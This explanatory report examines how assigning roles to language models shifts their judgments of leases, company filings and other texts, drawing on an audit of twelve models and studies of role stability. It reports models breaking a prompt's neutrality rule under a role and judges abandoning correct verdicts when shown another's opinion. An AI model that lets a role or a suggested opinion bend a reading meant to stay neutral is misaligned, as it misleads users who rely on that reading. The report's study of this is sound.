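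The invented figures fit a case in which the impartial reader has an even chance of rejecting each of 18 leases and always gives the same verdict on each of the other 82. Two neutral readings will then disagree on 9 leases on average. Suppose the adviser always rejects the 18 doubtful leases and reverses the verdict on 12 of the settled ones. It will disagree with a single neutral reading on about 9 of the doubtful leases and all 12 of the reversed ones, or about 21 in total. That is 12 more than the disagreement between two neutral readings, but the role has changed the odds for 30 tenants, because it also affected all 18 with doubtful leases.

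Finding those leases takes repeated readings. If the impartial reader accepts a lease in ten runs out of ten and the adviser accepts it in one, the role has almost certainly changed the odds of acceptance. Smaller gaps are less reliable. A lease with an even chance of acceptance in both conditions will still show a gap of five or more acceptances about 4% of the time, so a set of 100 such leases would produce about four false alarms. Some of the ten runs should use different wordings, because repeating one wording shows only how much the verdict varies by chance.

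### Splitting a score into its parts

When the model returns scores, the same reasoning can separate a role's general strictness from its reaction to particular documents. Write $s_{r,d,k}$ for the score that role $r$ gives document $d$ on run $k$:

$$s_{r,d,k} = \mu + \delta_d + \rho_r + (\rho\delta)_{r,d} + \varepsilon_{r,d,k}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score, and $\delta_d$ is how much better or worse than average document $d$ is. The term $\rho_r$ is the effect role $r$ has on every document alike, $(\rho\delta)_{r,d}$ is the extra effect it has on document $d$, and $\varepsilon_{r,d,k}$ is run-to-run error.

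We can measure the adviser role's effect on two leases against the neutral condition. Lease A makes the tenant pay for repairs, and lease B lets the tenant leave with a month's notice.

| | Neutral score | Adviser's score | Shift | General strictness | Role-by-document part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lease A | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Lease B | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

The two shifts average −0.1. This is the signed shift, and it measures the adviser's general strictness. Subtracting it from each shift leaves the role-by-document part, which is −0.2 for lease A and +0.2 for lease B. The adviser is slightly stricter overall, but the larger effect is that it reacts more strongly to the terms that matter to a tenant. A charity could correct for the strictness by adding 0.1 to every score, but no single correction would remove the role-by-document part.

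With one run per condition, however, the last column also contains run-to-run error. If a second neutral run moved lease A's score by 0.2, the shift attributed to its repair clause could be chance. Suppose each score has a random error with standard deviation 0.1. Even if a role changed every lease's score equally, the measured shifts would vary around their average with a standard deviation of about 0.14, since each shift combines two errors. Averaging ten runs in each condition reduces this to about 0.045. Wording also needs its own term, which a study can estimate only by using several wordings of each role. With a single wording, its effect becomes part of $\rho_r$ and $(\rho\delta)_{r,d}$.

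The decomposition resembles one that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein apply to human judgement in *Noise* (2021). Level noise is the variation in judges' average severity, and corresponds to $\rho_r$. Pattern noise is the variation in how judges respond to particular cases, and its stable part corresponds to $(\rho\delta)_{r,d}$. Occasion noise is the inconsistency of one judge who sees the same case at different times, and corresponds to $\varepsilon_{r,d,k}$. It is hard to measure in people, who may remember the case, but easy to measure in a model that starts a new conversation each time. The comparison is limited because *Noise* is concerned with judges who are supposed to be interchangeable, whereas a model's role is assigned on purpose and the resulting variation may be wanted.

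In the audit of company filings, a role's effect seems to depend partly on the filing. If roles differed only in general strictness, the spread across roles would be the same for every filing. On DeepSeek-V3.1, Asaad and colleagues found a mean spread of 0.52 for utilities and 0.66 for real estate. Each role fetched its own passages, so some of that difference may come from the passages they selected.

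### How stable is one role?

Three recent studies measured how much a model's answers vary while its role stays the same. None used verdicts on long documents, but together they suggest how much such verdicts might vary without a change of role, and what affects that variation.

Reusens and colleagues assigned five models roles from four categories: happiness, occupation, personality and political stance. Over five runs, each model filled in questionnaires, wrote essays and social media posts, and answered questions in short and longer chats. The study then checked how consistently the assigned trait appeared, using normalised entropy:

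$$H = -\frac{\sum_x P(x)\log P(x)}{\log |X|}$$

$P(x)$ is the share of answers with label $x$ and $|X|$ is the number of possible labels. Entropy is 0 if every answer has the same label and 1 if the labels are evenly spread. With two labels, a nine-to-one split already gives 0.47.

For Llama 3.3 70B, entropy was 0.07 when the assigned role was a happy or sad person, 0.23 for occupations, 0.27 for personalities and 0.40 for political stances. Questionnaires, essays and posts gave more consistent results than chat. Part of the inconsistency comes from neutral answers, which the study treats as random labels. Such answers are to be expected when, for example, a question about musical taste is used to detect a political stance. A verdict in a fixed form is more like a questionnaire than a chat, which is mildly encouraging for document judging. But a model can express its role consistently and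 still give varying verdicts on a particular lease.

Tosato and colleagues measured variation in models' individual answers to two standard personality questionnaires, which had 71 items in all, answered on a scale from 1 to 5. They used 250 random question orders and, in a separate test, 100 paraphrases of each item. Most of the experiments ran at temperature zero, so the variation comes mainly from reordering and rewording. Larger models were steadier, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 points. Rewording added significantly to the effect of reordering in the four models above 50 billion parameters, but not in the 19 smaller ones.

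Stability also depended on the role. Answers varied less when the model played a Buddhist monk than when it played its usual assistant, and varied more when it played a person with schizophrenia. The neutral reader's 5 flips on a rerun therefore may not hold for the tenants' adviser, so a lease study has to rerun both. Models that reasoned before answering were less consistent than the same models without reasoning, but that comparison used a temperature of 0.6, so it includes random sampling as well as the effect of question order.

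Guerra-Solano and Li tested five models on about 5,000 multiple-choice questions in each of 48 settings, which combined four ways of assigning the role, four task formats and three temperatures. The task format, such as whether the model had to explain its answer, affected the results more than the wording of the role did, and temperature generally mattered least. In a lease study, a change in the answer format could therefore outweigh the effect of the role.

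Their results also show that average accuracy can stay steady while individual answers change. For Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy in two settings differed by only 0.97 percentage points on average. Yet of the questions it answered correctly in at least one setting, it got 58% wrong in at least one other. This is a strict test, since a single wrong answer across 48 settings counts as a failure, and the figure falls to 44% with only 12 settings. The five models are also small, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and date from 2024.

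## Reading different passages or reading the same passages differently

Repeated runs can show that a role changes the verdict on a lease, but not how. Suppose the lease is 90 pages long and software fetches eight passages for the model to read. In the role of the tenants' adviser, the model may reject the lease because a query that mentions tenants fetched a repair clause that it never received in the role of an impartial reader. Or it may receive the clause in both roles and judge it differently. The developer can remove a disagreement caused by the passages by fetching the same ones for every role, but better retrieval won't help if the model judges the same passages differently in each role.

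Asaad and colleagues designed their audit to distinguish whether a role leads a model to use different passages or to read the same passages differently. They took 3,575 annual and quarterly reports from S&P 500 companies, covering 2013 to 2024, with at most six reports per company. From each report they kept management's discussion of the results, the risk factors, and the disclosures about market risk. Twelve open-weight models then judged every report in nine investor roles and as a neutral analyst. The relevant verdict here is the evidence score, from −1 (bearish) to +1 (bullish), which had to stay neutral whatever the role. The models also gave a personalised score, which could reflect the role.

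### The comparison

In the first condition, the role's description is part of the search query, so the role affects which passages are retrieved as well as how the model reads them. A change in the score could come from the passages, the reading, or both.

In the second condition, all ten roles read the same eight passages from each filing. The software retrieves these passages once, using a neutral query about the company's outlook, key risks and financial trajectory, and stores them for every role. The prompts now differ only in the description of the role, so any remaining change in the score must come from how each role reads the passages.

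For each model and condition, the audit estimates the effect of a role with a regression that has one intercept per filing. Write $s_{r,d}$ for the evidence score that role $r$ gives filing $d$:

$$s_{r,d} = \alpha_d + \beta_r + \varepsilon_{r,d}, \qquad \beta_{\text{neutral}} = 0$$

The intercept $\alpha_d$ absorbs whatever makes a filing good or bad news for every reader, so a filing from a bank in crisis can score low in all ten conditions without distorting the comparison. The coefficient $\beta_r$ is the effect of the role. It equals the signed shift because the audit keeps only filings with a valid score in every role. Any additional effect a role has on particular filings' scores is part of the error term $\varepsilon_{r,d}$.

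Retention is the share of the effect that survives when every role reads the same passages:

$$\text{retention}_r = \frac{|\beta_r^{\text{same passages}}|}{|\beta_r^{\text{own passages}}|}$$

On DeepSeek-V3.1, the short-seller role lowered the average score by 0.23 with its own passages and by 0.20 with the shared ones. About 87% of the drop therefore remained when the passages were shared, and the audit attributes the other 13% to evidence selection.

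How much of a change in score is attributed to the passages, and how much to the reading, depends on which combinations the audit ran. Suppose an impartial reader scores a long lease +0.2 on neutral passages, while the tenants' adviser scores it −0.2 on the same passages and −0.5 on passages fetched for that role. Reading then seems to account for 0.4 of the total change of 0.7, and selection for 0.3. But if the impartial reader would have scored the lease −0.3 on the adviser's passages, selection could instead account for 0.5 and reading for only 0.2. The two splits differ because the effect of the passages depends on who reads them. The audit never gave a role's passages to the neutral analyst, so only the first split is available. Asaad and colleagues call their decomposition an accounting exercise rather than a formal analysis of causes, and that caveat applies to the percentages below.

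### What survived identical passages

The main figures cover the short seller, the risk manager, the long-only investor, and an investor with an environmental, social and governance (ESG) mandate. When each role had its own passages, these roles moved the evidence score by an average of 0.20, ignoring direction. When the passages were identical, an average of 69% of the effect remained, ranging from 44% to 89% across models. Asaad and colleagues conclude that roles mainly change how models interpret evidence and, to a lesser extent, which evidence they see.

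The 69% is an average of ratios, so a drop from 0.06 to 0.01 counts as much as a drop from 0.60 to 0.10. If we instead average the audit's coefficients for each model before dividing, the mean effect falls from 0.20 to 0.16, so about 81% of it is retained. The mean spread across the nine roles also fell by only a quarter when they all read the same text.

The picture is less uniform role by role. The table averages the published coefficients over the twelve models, this time with their signs.

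| Role | What the prompt directs attention to | Own passages | Same passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short seller | Accounting concerns, hidden liabilities, downside risk | −0.30 | −0.26 |
| Risk manager | Hazards, tail risks, ambiguity | −0.27 | −0.25 |
| ESG investor | Governance, environmental and labour risk | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Retail investor | Nothing specific; a careful non-expert reading | −0.03 | −0.01 |
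| Sell-side analyst | Key takeaways, risks, next catalyst | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Value investor | Margin of safety, balance sheet, value traps | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Momentum trader | Recent results, changes in guidance | +0.01 | −0.05 |
| Long-only investor | Upside drivers, durable strengths | +0.11 | +0.05 |
| Credit analyst | Leverage, covenants, liquidity, deterioration | +0.14 | +0.05 |

Selection explains about a tenth of the short seller's effect, but half of the long-only investor's and nearly two thirds of the credit analyst's. The credit analyst is probably optimistic because large companies seldom struggle to pay their debts, so a query about debt and liquidity returns reassuring passages. Reading therefore matters more than selection for the two strongly bearish roles, which dominate the average, but not for every role.

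For the momentum trader, the two causes seem to work against each other. When the role fetches its own passages, its average effect is close to zero. On the shared passages, the effect is negative for ten of the twelve models, though usually small. A plausible explanation is that the role makes models judge the same text less favorably, while its query fetches passages about growth that offset this. A test that only let each role fetch its own passages would have shown almost no average effect for this role.

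The effect of evidence selection also depends on how much the passages differ between roles, and in this audit they did not differ much. The median overlap of 0.66 means that two roles typically shared six or seven of their eight passages. On DeepSeek-V3.1, 20.9% of the short seller's passages came from the risk factors, compared with 13.9% of the neutral analyst's. A model that writes its own searches and follows up what it finds could assemble a far more one-sided set, and selection could then have a larger effect.

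Research on summaries gives some idea of what happens when the input changes more. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) replaced company disclosures with summaries written by a model and measured how often a second model changed its decision to buy, hold or sell. klementoninvesting, in *Flippin’ heck*, an investment newsletter, appears to describe the same experiment, and reports that between a quarter and a third of recommendations changed, compared with 9% to 11% when the model reread the full text. The model's role stayed the same throughout, so changing what it read was enough to change its recommendations.

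Asaad and colleagues also gave the models 16 and 32 passages instead of eight, and retention stayed between 87% and 98%. They also hid the companies' names, in case the models were using information about each firm from their training data, and at least 97% of the role effect remained. These checks are useful, but they covered only two of the twelve models.

The explanations that accompany the scores changed too. The audit converted each explanation from DeepSeek-V3.1 into an embedding and compared it with the neutral analyst's explanation of the same filing. Median similarity rose from 0.72 with separate passages to 0.81 with shared ones. So the passages affect what a model discusses, even where they have less influence on the score. The model's stated confidence stayed mostly between 0.7 and 0.8 in every role, so it did not reveal these changes.

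### Differences between models

The twelve models differed far more than the averages suggest. "Mean effect" in the table is the average size of the effect across the four headline roles with their own passages. The last two columns give signed effects on the shared passages.

| Model | Mean effect | Retained | Short seller | Credit analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.20 | 76% | −0.20 | −0.01 |
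| gpt-oss-120b | 0.30 | 82% | −0.33 | +0.11 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.14 | 60% | −0.10 | +0.15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.25 | 74% | −0.43 | +0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 | 72% | −0.72 | −0.14 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.29 | 62% | −0.38 | +0.04 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.23 | 59% | −0.34 | +0.09 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.22 | 64% | −0.25 | +0.10 |
| gemma-4-31B | 0.02 | 58% | +0.01 | +0.17 |
| gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.13 | 85% | −0.14 | +0.05 |
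| gemma-4-E4B | 0.12 | 89% | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| gemma-4-E2B | 0.08 | 44% | −0.10 | −0.02 |

As a short seller, Llama-3.1-8B scored the average filing 0.72 lower than it did as a neutral analyst, more than a third of the whole scale, although the passages were identical. The same role changed gemma-4-31B's average score by only 0.01, but as a credit analyst it raised the average score by 0.17, and by 0.30 with its own passages. No other model reacted as strongly to that role. The headline average of 0.02 in the table leaves out the credit analyst, so it makes gemma-4-31B look steadier than it is.

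Model size does not predict stability. The larger gpt-oss model was about twice as sensitive as the smaller one, the larger Llama was less sensitive than the smaller, and the Gemma models showed no clear order. DeepSeek-V3.1, by far the largest of the twelve at roughly 685 billion parameters, had average sensitivity.

The models did not all shift in the same direction. Asaad and colleagues' coefficients show that the two smallest Gemma models became more optimistic in the risk manager role, by 0.12 and 0.05 on shared passages, unlike the other ten models. This contradicts the paper's statement that all twelve shift the same way within each of the short seller, risk manager and long-only investor roles.

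Llama-3.1-8B, which stood out in the relevance study by Mohtadi and colleagues, was also sensitive to roles in *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges. A "lenient" role lowered its accuracy by 10.2 percentage points, while six roles moved Qwen3-14B's by only 0.08. A model that is steady in short answers may not be steady in long ones. Phi-4-mini lost 11.9 points in a "strict" role when it could reason at length, because its reasoning began to cast doubt on correct answers.

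### Whether the scores still mean anything

The scores' link with later share prices suggests that they remain informative when a model is given a role, so a shift in their level can matter. The strength of that link varied widely between models. Over a year, the companies with the highest scores outperformed those with the lowest by 6.35 percentage points for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, but by only 0.32 for Llama-3.1-8B. In every role, companies with higher scores also had less volatile share prices over the next 21 trading days, even for the risk manager, whose scores barely predicted returns.

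Most of these filings, and the price movements that followed them, predate the models' training. A model trained in 2024 may already have learned which way shares moved between 2018 and 2020, a problem Li, Wang and Ma (2026) call parametric look-ahead bias. The check with hidden names showed that memory does not explain the role effect, but it did not test the returns, so some of the models' apparent foresight could come from memory of those price movements.

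The returns also cannot show whether the neutral score or the short seller's is right, because they test only how the companies rank, not the level of the scores.

### The Coca-Cola report

Asaad and colleagues work through one filing in detail, Coca-Cola's quarterly report of October 2023. It contains the cash passage that the short seller's own query narrowly missed, and it describes a dispute with the US tax authorities. Coca-Cola put its potential liability at $5.6 billion for 2007 to 2009, and its estimates for later years kept growing.

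The long-only investor and the short seller read the same passages differently. Their evidence scores were 1.20 apart when each role fetched its own passages. On identical passages the scores were 0.50 apart, and the long-only investor gave +0.20 and recommended BUY, while the short seller gave −0.30 and recommended SELL. Their explanations overlap considerably. The long-only investor calls the tax litigation "a known risk but manageable". The short seller treats the $5.6 billion as a major red flag, suspects management of overconfidence, and worries about the 120 days that the company takes to pay its suppliers.

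The neutral analyst also scored the evidence at +0.20 and recommended HOLD. So on identical passages, the long-only investor did not drift, and the whole gap of 0.50 came from the short seller. The short seller was not necessarily wrong, since a possible bill worth more than a third of the company's cash and similar holdings is a reasonable concern.

The change from BUY to SELL is weaker evidence of drift than it looks, because those labels are part of the personalised recommendation, which the prompt allowed to depend on the role. The long-only investor and the neutral analyst gave the same evidence score but different recommendations, as the design intended. Only the gap between the evidence scores breaks the prompt's rule, since that score was not supposed to depend on the role.

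Holding the passages fixed reduced the gap on this filing from 1.20 to 0.50, removing 58% of the disagreement. Interpretation therefore accounts for the remaining 42%, which is the smaller part, although Asaad and colleagues conclude that it is the larger.

The general result still holds despite this filing, which is atypical. They picked it because it had the widest gap between these two roles among all 3,575 filings when each role fetched its own passages. This choice favours filings where the fetched passages happened to push the roles unusually far apart. Averaged over all filings, the same two roles on the same model were 0.43 apart with their own passages and 0.34 apart with shared ones, so 79% of the gap remained.

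As with Coca-Cola's filing, selection mattered a great deal for a 2021 report from the chip maker AMD. In the short seller's role, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave an evidence score 0.50 higher with the shared passages than with its own. With its own passages it had focused on restrictive debt and a possible write-down from a merger, but with the shared ones it focused on a 93% rise in revenue. The average split between selection and reading is not much of a guide for someone who receives a single verdict.

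### Other kinds of text

Asaad and colleagues ran a smaller version of the test on three other kinds of document, using only DeepSeek-V3.1. They supplied the text directly, so evidence selection played no part. The model had to judge how well a text supported a given conclusion, and each set of documents had its own three roles:

- For 500 government reports, the conclusion was the report's own expert summary, and the roles included a fiscal hawk and a public-interest analyst.
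- For 200 collections of abstracts from medical trials, it was a published synthesis of those trials. The readers were a clinician, a payer and a patient advocate.
- For 200 court opinions, it was the claim that the court's reasoning supported its decision. A judicial clerk, a trial practitioner and a legal scholar judged it.

The median role effect was 0.14 for the company filings, 0.114 for the medical syntheses, 0.024 for the government reports and 0.012 for the court opinions. Asaad and colleagues suggest that drift is larger when a text leaves more room for interpretation. Two investors can read the same annual report and disagree about the company's prospects without either getting a fact wrong. A court writes its opinion to support the conclusion it reaches, so readers should have less to argue about.

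The idea is plausible, and it would apply to leases, but the medical syntheses fit it poorly. In a lease, any adviser should read a clause that sets the rent at £900 a month the same way, but advisers could disagree about one that makes the tenant responsible for "reasonable wear". The medical syntheses are among the texts that supposedly leave little room for interpretation, yet their median effect was more than four times that of the government reports and not far below that of the filings. The payer's effect was 0.140, the same as the median for filings.

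The tasks also differed in more than their texts. With the filings, the model had to make an open judgement about a company, whereas in the other tasks it had to judge whether a text supported a conclusion that the text was known to support. If the neutral score was already near the top of the scale, a role could not raise it much. The roles differed too, and a legal scholar has less reason to lean one way than a short seller does. A better test would keep the role and the question the same and vary only the text. Several people could first read each lease, and their disagreement would measure how much room it leaves for interpretation. If the idea is right, a role should move the model's verdict most on the leases that divided the human readers.

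### Interpretation or obedience

Even where the passages are identical, the model may be following instructions rather than interpreting the text differently. Several role prompts contain instructions that would make a compliant model's account more positive or more negative, such as the long-only investor's instruction to "lean toward" upside. Only the neutral prompt includes the instruction "Reason only from the evidence shown to you".

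These instructions do not strictly contradict the system prompt, because the model could keep the evidence score neutral and put all of its scepticism into the personalised one. A change in the evidence score is therefore still a failure to follow an instruction. It is unclear whether the role changed the model's assessment of the company or the model merely prioritised the role description over the neutrality rule.

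The pattern across roles gives some support to the idea that the models are obeying the prompt. The two prompts that tell the model to look for problems have the largest negative effects, and the retail investor's prompt, which favors neither a higher nor a lower score, has an average effect of almost zero. But obedience does not easily explain the credit analyst results. That prompt directs attention to leverage and the probability of deterioration, which should lower the score, yet most models raised it. They seem to have been answering a different question, whether the company can pay its debts.

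Other work makes it credible that a role could lead a model to neglect a rule. Ji and colleagues found that adding a role made models worse at following explicit constraints. Compliance dropped most for rules about the content of the reply and held up better for rules about its format. A demand for a neutral score is also a rule about content, although a much vaguer one than the word counts and forbidden words in that study.

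Testing bare role labels would help to settle the matter, because a prompt containing only "You are a short seller" would still carry whatever the model associates with short sellers but would not tell it to look for anything. *Who Should Be on the Panel?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing experiment. In it, gpt-oss-120b, one of the twelve audited models, traded shares under the names of well-known investors. Its prompts named each investor but did not describe their style, and every trader on a stock read the same daily brief. A panel of six traders chosen to suit each stock returned 16.1% over 2025, about nine percentage points more than a fixed panel, although the two panels usually differed in only one or two names.

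So a name alone seems enough to change what this model does with identical information. That counts against the view that drift is only obedience to phrases like "lean toward". But the traders were making recommendations to buy or sell, on which a value investor and a trend follower may properly differ. The experiment had no neutral reader and no score that was supposed to stay the same. It is also hard to infer decisions from returns, since a few different decisions in a volatile month can change a year's result.

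A direct test would need four versions of each prompt: the occupation alone, the instruction alone, both together, and neither. All four should include the sentence about reasoning only from the evidence. If "You are a short seller" lowered the score by 0.25 without the instruction to probe for problems, the occupation would account for most of the drift. If it had no effect, a developer could remove most of the drift by deleting the sentence that gives that instruction.

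### Closed models

All twelve audited models are open-weight, so the audit did not cover the closed frontier models behind the best-known chatbots. No later study appears to have repeated it on such a model. The existing evidence on closed models comes from tests that only partly resemble the audit.

In *Same Claim, Different Judgment*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 22 models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether financial claims were true. Each model judged each claim once without context and again with a scenario that described an investor, such as a retail investor who follows the crowd. The scenarios shifted the verdicts of both commercial and open models, most strongly when they described retail investors or people who follow the crowd. Larger models' verdicts shifted less, a pattern that the audit of filings did not find.

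The two studies measure different things, however. Liu and colleagues used single claims rather than long documents. They also measured the change in a model's overall F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, and in which opposite flips can cancel out. Only 23 of the 144 claims in each language were true, so a few changed answers could greatly change the results for true claims. Many scenarios also told the model which bias to adopt, so its answers may again reflect obedience.

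Ji and colleagues found that compliance also fell in closed models, by 17 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20 for GPT-5.4 and 29 for Gemini 3 Flash.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested closed models as judges of other systems' work, adding a sentence to the system prompt that gave someone else's prior opinion. When that opinion contradicted the judge's own verdict, Claude Opus 4.7 abandoned between 36% and 48% of its initially correct verdicts, depending on the dataset. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned fewer, 26% and 10% on two of the same datasets. An opinion about the case is a much stronger hint than an occupation, because "An expert thinks this lease is unfair" supplies an answer and "You are an adviser to tenants" does not. These rates are therefore weak evidence of how far a role alone would move the same models.

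## When a different verdict is a legitimate response to a user's goals

Two tenants can agree about every clause in a lease and still be right to make different decisions about it, because a bad lease would hurt one of them far more than the other. A model may therefore be right to give them different advice. A changed verdict on identical passages isn't enough to show that something went wrong. We also need to know whether the model's reading of the passages changed or only its advice.

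### Evidence, standard and goal

A verdict such as "not acceptable" combines a reading of the evidence, a goal and a standard of proof. For the lease, the reading is the probability that it is harmful. Suppose "harmful" means that the lease will leave the tenant at least £1,000 worse off than an ordinary lease on a similar flat. The goal determines how much the user would lose by signing a harmful lease or by rejecting a harmless one. The standard of proof is how probable harm must be before the user should reject the lease.

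For a user who decides alone, the standard follows from the costs. Write $p$ for the probability of harm, $C_R$ for the cost of wrongly rejecting a harmless lease, and $C_A$ for the cost of wrongly accepting a harmful one. Rejecting the lease has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_R$, and accepting it has an expected cost of $pC_A$. Rejection is the cheaper choice when

$$p > \frac{C_R}{C_R + C_A}$$

Suppose the model estimates a 0.30 probability that a lease is harmful. For a tenant with no savings, signing a harmful lease might be four times as bad as rejecting a good one. With losses of 4 and 1, the threshold for rejecting is a 0.2 probability of harm, so this tenant should reject the lease. The expected loss is 0.7 for rejecting and 1.2 for accepting. Another tenant has to leave their current flat on Friday, so losing a good lease would be as bad as signing a harmful one. The threshold is then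 0.5, and this tenant should accept.

An institution can also set the standard itself. A civil court in England decides whether a claim is more likely true than not, whatever the parties stand to lose. A housing charity could likewise apply one threshold to everyone who uses its website.

Now suppose that the model returns 0.55 instead of 0.30 when it acts as an adviser to tenants. Here the reading itself has changed.

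| | Probability of harm 0.30 | Probability of harm 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant with no savings (threshold 0.2) | Reject | Reject |
| Tenant who must move on Friday (threshold 0.5) | Accept | Reject |

The tenant with no savings gets the same advice either way, so the recommendation doesn't show the drift. The other tenant's advice changes from "accept" to "reject", just as it would if the probability had stayed at 0.30 and the threshold had fallen to 0.2. A developer who records only recommendations can't tell whether the probability or the threshold changed, and has to ask the model for the probability as well.

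### The argument and its weak points

The case for letting the recommendation vary while the reading stays fixed has four steps:

1. What a user should do depends on the probability of harm and on the costs of the two possible mistakes.
2. Those costs can differ between users even when neither user is wrong about anything.
3. A user's goals do not affect how likely the lease is to cause a particular harm. A tenant who dreads repair bills is no more likely to receive one.
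4. A model with the same text, the same question and the same information should therefore give every user the same probability, even if its advice differs.

Asaad and colleagues treat an investor's risk tolerance or preference for growing companies as a legitimate reason to change the recommendation, but not the evidence score.

The third step is true of goals but not of every fact about a user. A tenant who moves every year is less likely to be living in the flat when the boiler fails. A user profile that includes this fact should therefore change the model's estimate of how likely the lease is to harm the tenant. It should not change the answer to a question about the lease alone, such as who pays for a new boiler. An auditor who asks the model about harm to the user could therefore mistake a proper use of information for drift.

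A more philosophical objection to the fourth step also fails to justify the drift. Some philosophers hold that one body of evidence can permit more than one degree of confidence, so two careful readers of the lease could settle on 0.30 and 0.55 without either making a mistake. Even then, nothing in the lease would explain why the model gives the higher figure as an adviser to tenants and the lower one otherwise. The difference comes from the sentence that assigns the role, which gives the tenant no reason to prefer the resulting figure.

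### Whether evidence and values can be separated

The argument assumes that a model can read the evidence without considering what anyone stands to lose. Philosophers of science have debated a similar assumption since the 1950s. They call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence "inductive risk."

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot keep values out of their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we should demand much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

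If Rudner is right, a yes-or-no verdict on evidence always depends on a standard of proof. Answering "Does this lease put more of the repair costs on the tenant than is usual?" requires a cut-off for how probable a "yes" must be, and if the prompt doesn't supply one, the model has to choose it. In the role of an adviser to tenants, the model might choose a lower cut-off, and its answer could then change from "no" to "yes" even though its estimate of the probability stayed the same. The developer could prevent this by stating the cut-off in the prompt.

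Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. One hypothesis may matter to many decisions with different stakes. Someone vaccinating children should demand more certainty that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus than someone vaccinating animals, so no single threshold for accepting the hypothesis could suit both.

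The lease calculation follows Jeffrey's approach, since the model reports 0.30 and each tenant applies their own costs. This approach works only when the probability is about something definite. No later event could show that an evidence score of +0.2 in the audit of company filings was right or wrong. Two roles might expect the same future for a company and still give it different scores, because a short seller wants more good news before calling a filing mildly bullish. Some of the measured drift may therefore reflect how the roles use the scale rather than what the model expects to happen. Asking for the probability that operating profit will fall next year would remove much of that ambiguity.

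Rudner had anticipated the proposal to report probabilities. He argued that a scientist who settles on a probability has accepted another hypothesis, that this probability is correct. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that someone can be 30% confident in a claim without also judging that confidence to be correct.

*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Heather Douglas, 2000) points out that researchers make many uncertain choices before they have a probability to report. In one of its examples, pathologists evaluated the same liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant, three times between 1978 and 1990. Their tumour counts differed because some slides were hard to classify. Counting a doubtful slide as a tumour risks a false alarm, and not counting it risks missing a danger. Douglas argues that the consequences of those errors are relevant to the choice, so values influence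 the data before anyone uses them to calculate a probability.

A model that reads a lease faces comparable choices. To reach a probability of 0.30, it has to decide whether "reasonable wear" covers a threadbare carpet, whether a court would enforce a dubious clause, and which other leases count as ordinary. Douglas's argument suggests that no prompt can remove values from these choices. But a developer can make the choices once for all users and publish them, for example by telling the model to treat a clause as enforceable unless a statute plainly forbids it. The resulting probability would still depend on values, but not on who was asking.

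In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argues that values at this stage can help decide how much evidence is enough but cannot take the place of evidence. On her account, an adviser to tenants can't count every borderline clause as harmful just because overlooking a harm is worse for a tenant than a false alarm.

A model can also count the same caution twice. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.15. The tenant with no savings should accept the lease, because the expected loss is 0.6 from accepting and 0.85 from rejecting. If the model raises the probability to 0.25 to protect this tenant, and the tenant then applies the threshold of 0.2, the tenant will reject the lease, even though the threshold already allowed for the greater harm of a bad lease. Caution should go into the threshold, where the tenant can see it and change it.

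### When the role notices something real

When advising tenants, the model may notice that clause 14 of a lease makes the tenant replace the boiler, a requirement it missed when reading impartially. It then raises its estimate of the probability of harm from 0.30 to 0.55, and the higher estimate is better because it accounts for the clause. The two readings should still agree, so the neutral one needs correcting. The landlord should also receive the corrected reading, because clause 14 is in the lease regardless of who asks.

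A developer can check whether the role found a real problem by adding the adviser's reason to the neutral prompt, as in "Consider clause 14, on the boiler", and seeing whether the probability rises. The added sentence should leave out the adviser's conclusion, because judges in *Grounded but Not Immune* often abandoned correct verdicts when they received someone else's opinion. A control run should mention a harmless clause instead, since pointing to any clause may suggest that it is a problem. If the probability rises to 0.52 when the prompt mentions clause 14 but only to 0.31 when it mentions the harmless clause, the adviser very likely noticed something real. If neither sentence moves it from 0.30, clause 14 probably does not explain the adviser's figure.

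An adviser to tenants may still give a lopsided reading even if every problem they find is real. An adviser to landlords might notice that clause 22 caps the tenant's repair bill at £200 a year. The neutral reader should consider both clauses before anyone treats the new probability as an improvement.

### When the role changes the question

Suppose the model estimates a 30% chance that the lease is harmful when advising tenants, and a 10% chance when advising landlords. The two estimates may be compatible if the first is for harm to the tenant and the second for harm to the landlord. In the audit of company filings, the model probably also answered a different question when it was assigned the role of credit analyst, since it seemed to judge whether a company could pay its debts.

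Answering a different question is legitimate when the user wanted that question answered and knows that it was. A bank considering a loan cares most about whether the company can repay it. The answer becomes a problem when software puts it in a field labelled as a general reading of the company, where someone thinking of buying shares may rely on it. Vague labels such as "acceptable" and "bullish" make the substitution hard to notice. Asking instead for the probability that the tenant will pay more than £1,000 for repairs within three years gives both advisers the same question.

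### When the text supports several readings

Some questions about a text have more than one defensible answer, such as which of two stories is more similar to a third. Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) put this question to three open-weight models in *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*. They gave each model 31 roles, which they call personas. Eighteen were "practitioners", such as a feminist literary critic, a psychoanalyst and a fact checker, and the other 13 were lay people, such as a taxi driver and a nurse. Each model judged 200 sets of stories ten times in each role.

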